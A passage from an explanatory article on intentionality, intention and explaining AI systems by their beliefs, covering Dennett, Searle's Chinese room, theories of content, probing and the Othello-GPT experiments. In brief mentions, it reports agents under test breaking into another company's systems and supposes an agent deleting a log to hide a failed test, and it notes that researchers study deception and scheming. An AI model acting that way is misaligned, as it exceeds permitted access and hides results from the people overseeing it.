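# Understanding machines through their thoughts: intentionality, intention and unexpected behaviour in AI systems

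## What it means to explain a machine's action by its thoughts

People ordinarily explain someone's actions by what that person believed, wanted or intended, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Users and engineers explain machines this way too. They say that a chatbot "thought" a question was a joke, or that a program "wanted" to pass its test, some as shorthand and others literally. Whether such an explanation can be true of an AI system, and what evidence would support it, is a question for philosophers of mind and for experimenters. The question becomes pressing when a system does something nobody expected, as when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, or when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. AI safety researchers also define deception and scheming (the covert pursuit of a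 goal) by what a model believes and intends. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that such terms describe a model usefully only if its beliefs can be used to predict its actions.

### One action, two explanations

Jim tells Jane that he is going to get a cup of coffee, stands up and walks to the kitchen. A physiologist could explain the walk by the signals that ran from Jim's brain to his legs and the muscles that contracted in response. Jane explains it by saying that Jim wanted coffee and believed there was a fresh pot in the kitchen. Both explanations can be true. But as Eronen argues in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Jane's explanation also lets us infer what Jim would have done if his beliefs had been different. If he had believed that the coffee was finished, he would probably have gone straight to the cafeteria. We can't infer this from the physiologist's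 account of this particular walk.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that the physical explanation would fall short even if physiologists knew far more. He imagines Martians who can predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians would still miss something if they did not see that countless other finger movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

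Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, argues that we may explain behaviour by belief and desire only where doing so groups together episodes that no single mechanism covers. He therefore rejects as false the claim that a thermostat "wants" the room at 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing its switch will bring this about, because one physical generalisation covers everything the thermostat does: its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. An animal searching for food, by contrast, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. What these episodes have in common is that each time the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and made that movement. Anyone who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow.

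The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, by this test, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no wants about flies. Bennett accepts this for a creature in which one kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, and replies that hardly anyone has a strong intuition against it. He may be right, but the test then depends on what people find intuitive. Bennett also allows that the test is a matter of degree.

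None of this shows that beliefs cause behaviour rather than merely fit it. Critics of Dennett have complained that beliefs, as he conceives them, cause nothing, and that brain states do all the causing. Eronen's answer draws on interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if altering X would change Y while everything off the causal path from X to Y stayed fixed. The alteration must affect Y only through X. In experiments on false memory, for instance, subjects watch a film of a pickpocket in a black hat, are later told that the hat was red, and then report a red hat. The experimenters changed a belief, and the subjects' reports changed with it. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, defends the same view of scientific psychology in general, on which it explains an outcome by specifying how that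 outcome would have differed if an intervention had altered a psychological state. Explanations of machines can meet or fail the same standard, and in one respect they are easier to test, because an experimenter can change a machine's internal states directly.

### Intentionality and intention

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Jim's belief is about the coffee in the kitchen, and a map is about a stretch of country. The term comes from the medieval Latin *intentio*, and ultimately from *tendere*, which suggested a mind aimed at its objects as an archer aims a bow. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense, which is a commitment to bring something about or the purpose with which someone acts.

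Intentions have intentionality, because a person who intends to fetch coffee has a state of mind about coffee. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it too, though most of them do not commit anyone to anything. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards something that could be true or false, such as that there is coffee in the kitchen. Aboutness is puzzling because a state of mind can be about something that does not exist. People can admire Sherlock Holmes even though they could never kick him, and Jim can believe there is coffee in a pot that somebody emptied an hour ago.

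In the standard example of intention, a person switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The person intentionally turned on the light but did not intentionally alert the burglar. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* give the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 explanation, which is that the person wanted to turn on the light, not to alert the burglar.

The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion, because in philosophy an intentional state is any state that is about something, whereas an intentional act is one that somebody does on purpose. The difference matters in practice for machines. Evidence that a program has an internal state about the position on a game board is evidence of intentionality, but it does not by itself show that the program intends to win.

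### How a language model works

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models. Such a model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given all those before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "To be or not to", a language model should assign the highest probability to the token "be". Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces everything that a chatbot writes.

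The model itself is a neural network, made of many layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The network turns every token into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" come to reflect that the word refers to the class. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They are specific to one input, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), treat the weights as the store of what a model has learned, and look among the activations for anything that might represent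 the world.

A model's weights are set by a training algorithm rather than by hand. In pre-training, the algorithm runs the network on a passage of existing text, compares its predictions with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text very well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main forms of reinforcement learning: one bases the reward on human preferences, and the other on something a program can verify, such as the correct answer to a mathematical problem. In both, developers choose what to reward, but they don't design the procedure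 that earns the reward, which emerges in the weights during training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Talk of belief may help explain a language model's behaviour even though the model predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that next-token prediction is a single mechanism covering everything the model does, like a thermostat's, and so leaves nothing for belief to explain. The inference overlooks later training, which optimises for things other than prediction, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Bennett's test also counts against it. "It outputs a probable token" is true of every output but cannot be used to predict which token will be probable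 after a given question, whereas "the switch closes at 66 degrees" can be used to predict when the thermostat will act. Experiments must then establish whether descriptions in terms of belief and desire predict a model's behaviour any better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* concludes that such descriptions were not necessarily productive for early models, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for the descriptions to predict them well. The paper leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

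Developers now train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube". A reasoning model goes through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean, giving the mention of morning light as its reason. The model produces these steps the same way it produces the answer, one token at a time. The steps can influence the answer because the network takes them as input when it computes later tokens, but they are not a direct record of its activations.

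An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A user typically states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a request, such as to open a web page or run a program. The surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, turns this output into an action by carrying out the request. It then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A transcript is the record of one such run, including the actions, their results and, if it was saved, the chain of thought.

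### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic tools for studying what happens between a model's input and output. One is the probe, a small classifier that they train to read one piece of information from the model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. To test whether a model tracks this, researchers collect its activations for many sentences, label them by whether the subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information.

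Probing can show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner stress that probing on its own gives only a correlation. Finding the cause requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Lasri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* with BERT, an early language model that fills in gaps in a sentence. Erasing the information about number from BERT's activations impaired its choice of verb, which is strong evidence that BERT had relied on that information.

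Under Woodward's conditions, however, erasure has a weakness, because an edit that damages a network in some general way could also spoil its grammar. A more telling test is to replace a representation with a specific alternative and predict the new result. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how researchers at Anthropic did this with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the values that represented "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model produced "little" instead of "large". As in the example of Jim and the cafeteria, changing the state in a known way changed the behaviour to what the new state would lead one to expect.

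### Three things that people call a machine's thoughts

Someone who claims to have read a machine's thoughts may mean any of three things. Often they mean the chain of thought, which anyone with the text can read. Anthropic has used the word "thoughts" for the activity inside the network, which takes instruments to study and may never be expressed in words. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) describes a case in which Claude was composing a rhyme. When researchers removed the concept "rabbit" from its internal state, the line ended in "habit" instead. Sometimes people mean the model's answer when they ask it afterwards why it did what it did.

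In the sugar cube example, the model gave its answer first and then explained that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee, and that people keep sugar on a high shelf. The process that selected "sugar cube" took place in the model's activations, before it wrote any of this explanation. Something in those activations may have corresponded to the stated reasons, or the model may have composed the reasons to suit an answer it had reached in another way. We cannot tell which from the text alone.

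Questions about a model's own states raise the same difficulty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may make up claims about their mental states. Its experiments therefore inject a concept into a model's activations and then compare the model's report with the injected concept. They find that models have a limited ability to report correctly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-reports as weak evidence and distinguishes behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms as levels of description.

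Explaining a machine's action by its thoughts requires answering three questions. Do its internal states have content, meaning that they are about something and can be correct or mistaken? Does it have intentions, or only outputs that look purposeful to an observer? And do the records that people can read show what caused the action? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. A model could also have both and still write a chain of thought that misdescribes them, which is a serious problem for anyone investigating an incident from the transcript alone.

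## Whether a machine's internal states are about anything

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. The shopper's own thought seems to have original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because it is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. The philosopher John Searle drew the contrast in 1992 with three sentences about thirst, which *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) quotes. "I am thirsty" reports a state that is really directed at drinking. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because a lawn has no desires. The French "j'ai grand soif" does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way.

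When a language model writes that Paris is in France, readers can take the words to be about Paris, as they would with words in a book. This doesn't settle whether the activations that produced the words are about anything. They might be about something in their own right, as a person's thirst is, or only because people give them a meaning, as with a French sentence. They might also be about nothing, like the state of a dry lawn that people describe as thirsty.

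### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program can never by itself give a machine intentionality. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself shut in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, though he doesn't know they are questions. He copies out the symbols that the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

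His target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with weak AI, on which computers only simulate thought, and the simulation is useful for studying the mind as other simulations are for studying the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle also meant to refute functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in neurons or in transistors. He later reduced the argument to three premises:

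1. A program works on symbols purely by their form.
2. Thoughts have content, which means that they are about things.
3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.

If all three premises are true, running a program is not enough for having thoughts. Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, and most of the argument's opponents accept the first, so the main dispute is over the third. Searle supports it with the example of the room, where the man has every rule that the program has but understands nothing.

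Defenders of strong AI answered that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also thought it ridiculous that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce something that does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his further objection that the systems reply would put minds everywhere, since even a stomach processes information at some level of description.

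The point about memorising is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a man must understand whatever a process running in his head understands, and a defender of the systems reply will deny this. The stomach example is a better objection, because answering it requires a condition that an understanding system meets and a digesting one fails.

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. He added, fairly, that anyone who makes this reply already concedes his main point, since they require something besides a program. But his answer works only if what the symbols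 are about has to be available to the person inside the robot, and anyone who thinks that causal connections fix what a symbol is about will reject that requirement.

### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary in that language goes from symbols to other symbols and never reaches the things they name. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders. The octopus becomes very good at predicting how one islander will answer the other, but it has never seen a tree or a catapult and could not pick one out.

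Cappelen and Dever call the last requirement "an insane standard". People use the name "Gödel" to refer to Gödel even when everything they believe about him is false, because they got the name from others who were already using it, and we can refer to Plato though nobody alive has met him. On this view, which philosophers call externalism, a causal chain connects a model trained on human writing, through the writers, to the things they wrote about. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly point out that cats caused the text that shaped a model's activations about cats. They add that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about the sort of world that produces such messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Many current models take images as well as text, so an objection to text-only learning does not apply to them.

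These replies show that a machine's internal states can easily have a causal connection with the world, but that connection isn't enough to explain what they are about. A model's activations have some causal connection with nearly everything anyone has written about, so a theory of content has to explain why one of them is about cats in particular.

### Theories of content, and how each allows for error

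Naturalistic theories of content try to explain how physical processes can make a state about something, without assuming meaning at the outset. Each theory has to allow for error. As Millière and Buckner argue, the capacity to be incorrect separates a representation from a mere effect or a reflex.

Informational theories start from cases like smoke, which carries information about fire. Fred Dretske defined this in 1981. A state s carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions,

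P(p | s) = 1

Other theorists ask only that the state make p more probable. If content is nothing more than information, Dretske's strict definition rules out error, because a state that occurs only when there is a fire can never wrongly indicate one. Dretske therefore proposed that the information a state carried while the creature was learning fixes what it represents. After the learning period, the state can occur by mistake.

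Causal theories hold that what a state is about depends on what causes it. If flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, then the state is about flies. But bees sometimes cause it too, so one could equally say that the state is about flies-or-bees and is never wrong, which is known as the disjunction problem. Dennis Stampe proposed that a state represents whatever it correlates with under optimal conditions. Jerry Fodor's solution relied on an asymmetry between causes. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra" only because zebras cause that thought, but zebras would cause it even if nobody had ever painted a mule. So the thought is about zebras, and is false of the mule. Fodor also required that a representation help cause behaviour in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning.

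According to structural theories, a set of internal states represents things as a map does, when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. The states misrepresent those things where the relations differ. But a pattern of relations usually fits many things besides the intended one, so a mismatch can count as an error only if something else determines what the states represent. Millière and Buckner add that such correspondences are everywhere, and that one matters only if the system's success depends on it.

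Teleosemantic theories, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, explain what a state represents by appeal to its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners by pumping it, and it keeps that function even when it fails. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies the idea to a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Evolution gave the frog's brain, eyes and tongue the function of catching flies, so the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. The philosopher Karen Neander, however, takes the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects, which include a drifting speck of dirt. Two people can therefore agree about an animal's whole evolutionary history and disagree about whether it made a mistake. Teleosemantics gives the best account of error of the four theories,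 but it does not always determine which error occurred.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves such as F5, D6, C3 therefore doesn't show which colour is on which square, and a reader has to follow the game to find out.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It still tended to produce legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

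This is good evidence of representation by an informational theory's standard, but that standard is low, because the list of moves completely determines the position. Anything from which one could recover the list, including the list itself, therefore carries information about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related worry about the probes. A powerful enough probe might recover the moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself, even though the model never computed it.

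To test this, the researchers edited the activations to "flip" a square without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that position. So the model uses the state that the probe reads, which meets Fodor's requirement that such states have causal effects.

The causal theories are harder to apply. If a program generated the lists of legal moves, there was never a physical square for the model's state to be about. The position exists only in an abstract game, and abstract positions do not cause things as physical objects do. A causal theorist could borrow Stampe's example of a barometer, whose reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Likewise, the moves determine both the position and the model's activations.

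A structural theory supports the claim that Othello-GPT's internal states represent the board. Millière and Buckner report that the geometry of its activations maps onto the board, and the edits show that its success depends on this correspondence. A teleosemantic theory also supports the claim, if training counts as selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does, because training keeps weights that reduce prediction errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism survive. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction. On this theory, a state that stands for a white disc is mistaken when the disc is black, because it isn't doing what training selected it to do.

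Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could test for mistakes of this kind. In their example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and correcting that state alone makes the verb singular, the model probably chose the wrong verb because it misrepresented the subject. Researchers could run the same test when a model makes an illegal move in Othello.

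Neander's toad suggests that the state might still mean only "these moves may come next" and not "this square is white". But the reading about the square explains more. Changing one square alters a whole set of permitted moves at once, and someone who takes the state to be about the square can predict all these changes from that single fact and the rules of Othello.

### What later work has added

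The Othello-GPT result was an early one, from a model of a small, closed world. Nanda and colleagues soon confirmed it with linear probes, which are among the simplest kind and so less likely to be working out the board by themselves. Later research has qualified the result. Work from 2024 suggests that Othello-GPT has no single compact procedure for tracking the board and instead combines the results of a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Vafa and colleagues, who studied navigation and logic puzzles as well as games, found that models can pass the usual tests even when their internal models of the domain are more or less incoherent. Millière and Buckner also find no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to play out future moves. A collection of rules can still be about the board, but it is harder to describe what the model does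 with the board as reasoning if it relies on such a collection.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on several further studies. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed the activations of Llama-2, a model trained only on text, and could read off where places are and when events happened. When plotted, the locations look much like a map of the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave the text-only model GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, and it then matched names for blues correctly. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models were given only the sequences, but their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometrical arrangement that theory predicted.

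The last of these bears directly on symbol grounding, because the models acquired information about something they had never observed from its effects. But hidden states in an artificial process are very different from cats and catapults, so the result may not extend to ordinary objects. Finding a map in Llama-2 with a probe also doesn't show that Llama-2 uses it. Millière and Buckner therefore consider the claim that ordinary language models exploit correspondences with the real world more controversial than the claim that Othello-GPT exploits one with its board.

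### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models' internal states do represent things. The conditions for representation come in degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little, but language models satisfy them much better. They acknowledge failures, such as when a model has learned that A is B but can't tell that B is A. They suggest that such a model has representations, but extremely complex ones that depend heavily on context.

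Function is the condition most open to dispute. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting words, and Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this task concerns only relations between words, so it gives no internal state the function of tracking the world. Mollo and Millière have replied that later training supplies this function, because people then rate a model's answers partly on whether they are true. Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model's states have content, when GPT-3 already wrote impressively without it. That objection was fair for the models of the time, but the later training of today's reasoning models is less marginal.

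Goldstein and Levinstein have a simpler answer to Butlin, though. They point out that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word, and that an argument ruling this out would also count against representation in human minds. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and animals represent their prey because doing so helps with both.

Cappelen and Dever think this approach is backwards. We are far more certain that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it, and Cappelen and Dever hold that the same is true of ChatGPT. They argue that it understands the question when it is asked for the capital of France, because it answers, and that anything that understands questions has beliefs, goals and the rest of a mind. They give Searle's Chinese room no weight because they see it as a few philosophers' reactions to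 a strange story, set against the judgments of hundreds of millions of users over billions of conversations. But the people outside Searle's room would make the same judgment as those users whether or not anything inside it understood Chinese, so a larger number of such judgments does not help to decide the matter.

Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about original intentionality. Suppose Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned words whose meaning other people had settled, so the content of her thought comes from outside her. Even her perceptions owe their content to evolution. If an outside origin makes content derived, much of human thought has derived content, yet people still have beliefs. Searle used "intrinsic" to mean the real thing, as opposed to a figure of speech or to things like sentences and pictures, and denied that the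 word excluded outside relations. Cappelen and Dever reply that they see no principled way of extending this list to a language model's states but not to ours.

Although they defend machine minds, they also doubt that looking inside a model can reveal what it is thinking about. Researchers may find a unit that responds most strongly to a certain image and label it a dog-snout detector. But the image is only a distribution of pixels, and the researchers were the ones who called it a snout. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina. This is a good objection to using a picture to decide what a state is about, but it has less force against the Othello experiment, where the label "white" predicted what would happen when somebody changed the state.

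In *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, Tortoreto (2026) proposes a category between original and derived intentionality, called dynamic derived intentionality. Words on a page have a fixed derived content, whereas a language model keeps producing new content to suit the context. Tortoreto argues that the model still lacks answerability, because it is not a subject whom others can hold to its commitments. Human implicit beliefs are like a model's states in that they are distributed, opaque and learned from statistics, but they belong to someone who is answerable. Tortoreto allows that a system with a different architecture could become answerable too. Answerability matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but it seems too strong a requirement for original content, at least for anyone who thinks that toads represent their prey, because toads are not answerable.

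### Words without intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even a language model's words have meaning. They argue that an utterance has a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. In their main example, Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false. They conclude that her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though everyone around her had a better interpretation. They extend the point to all language, because any set of marks has endless possible interpretations and a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear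 in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. The intention need not be conscious or explicit, as long as the speaker's thought explains her words.

Hattangadi and Schoubye's case against language models relies partly on how the models process text. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and "bat" receives the same number whether it means the animal or the equipment. But "bat" is represented identically only at the input, because attention then gives it different activations in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye also hold that any beliefs a model has are only about statistical correlations between tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Othello-GPT. Whether a model can have the intentions they require depends on what an intention is.

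Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to reply that an utterance can be meaningful without such an intention. On this theory, a linguistic form survives because its effects are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. Each new use inherits its function from earlier uses, whatever the speaker has in mind. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence, the history of those words does not help to explain the trail, so the ant has written nothing. The history does help to explain why a language model chooses a word, because training made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used that word.

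This reply handles the ant example, but it handles the "bat" example less well, because that word has inherited two functions and something must select one of them. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle what an ambiguous word referred to. The reply also applies only to words. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's internal states any content of their own, so its sentences could have meaning, as a shopping list does, while its activations were about nothing.

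### Consciousness

Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have states with original content. One reason comes from Searle's example of thirst, in which a conscious feeling is part of what makes "I am thirsty" true. Another is that nothing in the causes or history of the toad's state seems to settle whether it is about flies or about small dark things, whereas a person thinking about flies usually knows that she is. If this view is right, the Othello experiments show only that the model processes information, and we can't tell whether its states have original content until we can tell whether a machine is conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein set such theories aside because it is difficult to say whether an AI system could have the relevant experiences.

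Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough to make a language model's sentences mean something to it. Someone could carefully copy Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copyist is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist can read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copyist. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious language model might likewise produce sentences that meant nothing to it. On this view, the model would need to be committed to the truth of what it represents, so that it could be right or wrong by its own standards.

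The example shows that being conscious of a sign isn't enough to know what it means. It shows less about minds in general, because the copyist has other thoughts with content, such as thoughts about the shapes and the pen. It also leaves open whether consciousness is necessary, as Krzanowski acknowledges.

### Would derived content be enough?

If the sceptics are right that any content a model's states have is derived, it is unclear whether that content could still explain what the model does. The words on a shopping list explain what the shopper puts in her basket, but only because she reads them, and they don't explain how the paper behaves. Similarly, if only a researcher's label connected an activation with a white disc, the label would not explain the model's moves.

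A car's navigation system is a better comparison. Its map gets its content from surveyors and programmers. If the map shows a bridge that has collapsed, the error explains why the device directs drivers into a river, and correcting the map changes the directions. The device itself uses the map, so the explanation doesn't depend on anyone reading it. Othello-GPT's internal board is similar. Changing the state for one square changed the model's moves as changing the disc on that square would have. That result would stand even if the state owed all its content to the people who invented the game and recorded the moves. Derived content is enough for predicting a machine and intervening on it, provided that the machine's own processing depends on that content.

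Searle could accept all this and still deny that the navigation system believes there is a bridge. Dennett, who thinks that all content is a matter of interpretation, would say there is no further fact about whether it does. Both would still expect it to give the same directions. But representing the world does not explain why a system pursues a particular goal, or whether it has one. The navigation system gets its destination from the driver. Othello-GPT represents the board well enough to continue a game legally, which is all that Li and colleagues trained it to do, and nothing in their results suggests that it is trying to win.

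## What an intention is and whether a machine can have one

A program can represent a game board or a computer network without intending to do anything about it. The word "intention" also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to finish an article by the end of the month, typing with the intention of writing its first sentence, and typing the words intentionally. Philosophers have looked for what unites these, and disagree about which explains the others. When an AI agent deletes a file that its user needed, we can ask whether it had a plan it would have gone on to carry out, what it deleted the file for, and whether it deleted the file on purpose.

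### Three accounts of intention

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe calls an act intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the person's reason for acting and not merely for a cause. If a woman switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, we can ask why she switched on the light, and she can say that she wanted to read. If we ask why she alerted the burglar, she will reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing it. Answering "No particular reason" doesn't reject the question, because people do some things idly but still on purpose.

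People often explain an action by mentioning a larger one. Asked "Why are you breaking those eggs?", someone might answer "I'm making an omelette" or, about as well, "I'm going to make an omelette". Anscombe denied that the two answers are sharply distinct. On her view, the intention to make an omelette consists in the way breaking the eggs belongs to making the omelette, and it need not be a further state of mind behind the egg-breaking.

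Davidson's 1963 account does appeal to states of mind. A person acts with an intention when she favours actions of a certain kind, believes that this action is of that kind, and acts because of both. The "because" is causal, which creates a difficulty. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His want and his belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

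Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a similar case from the philosophical literature. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say the killing wasn't intentional because Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was. That explanation doesn't help with the climber, who knows whom he is holding. For an action to be intentional, a want and a belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

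He also came to think that his account was incomplete, because someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is not yet any action for a want and a belief to cause. Michael Bratman's 1987 account suits such cases best. Suppose that on Tuesday Anna decides to take the 8:10 train on Friday. She stops comparing trains with buses, turns down a colleague's suggestion of breakfast on Friday because it would clash, and starts to work out when she must leave the house. Her intention has settled how she will travel and raised questions about how to carry out the plan. Even her strongest desire would not have settled this, because she could have kept weighing the train against the bus until Friday morning. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment, which can be given up for a good reason but doesn't lapse whenever a slightly more attractive option turns up.

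### A thermostat, a chess program and an agent

We can explain why a thermostat switches on the heating by citing causes, such as the room cooling to 66 degrees, but not by citing the thermostat's reasons. Bennett objected to calling its setting a want and its reading a belief, as someone might to fit Davidson's account, because one physical generalisation already covers everything the thermostat does. The thermostat also has no options to compare, so there is nothing for a commitment to settle.

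A simple chess program fits Davidson's account better. It generates possible continuations, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. The scores work somewhat like wants and the continuations somewhat like beliefs about what will follow, and together they cause the move through a calculation about that move. Nothing in this process corresponds to the climber's trembling hands. But if the program starts its search afresh on every turn, it carries no plan from one turn to the next and so isn't committed to anything in Bratman's sense, even though we can say what each move was for. It may find a line that wins a rook in four moves, play the first move, and then switch to another line that scores a hundredth of a point more.

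An agent built on a language model will usually answer if asked "Why?", which neither of the other machines can do. But as the sugar cube example showed, a model can make up reasons to fit an answer it has already given. On Davidson's account, an action is intentional only if a represented goal and a represented fact led to it in the right way, and an agent's action could fail this condition. Suppose an agent's activations represent the fact that deleting a log would hide a failed test, and this representation disrupts the text the agent is generating, so that it writes a garbled command that happens to delete the log. Like the climber, the agent would have done what it had a "reason" to do, but by accident. Investigators who found the representation and the deleted log would still have to trace how one led to the other.

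Many agents meet Bratman's description on the surface. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write a plan as a list and then follow it. Like a chain of thought, the written plan can influence every later step. But it is a commitment only if the agent doesn't abandon it whenever it comes across something else it could do.

### Intended effects and side effects

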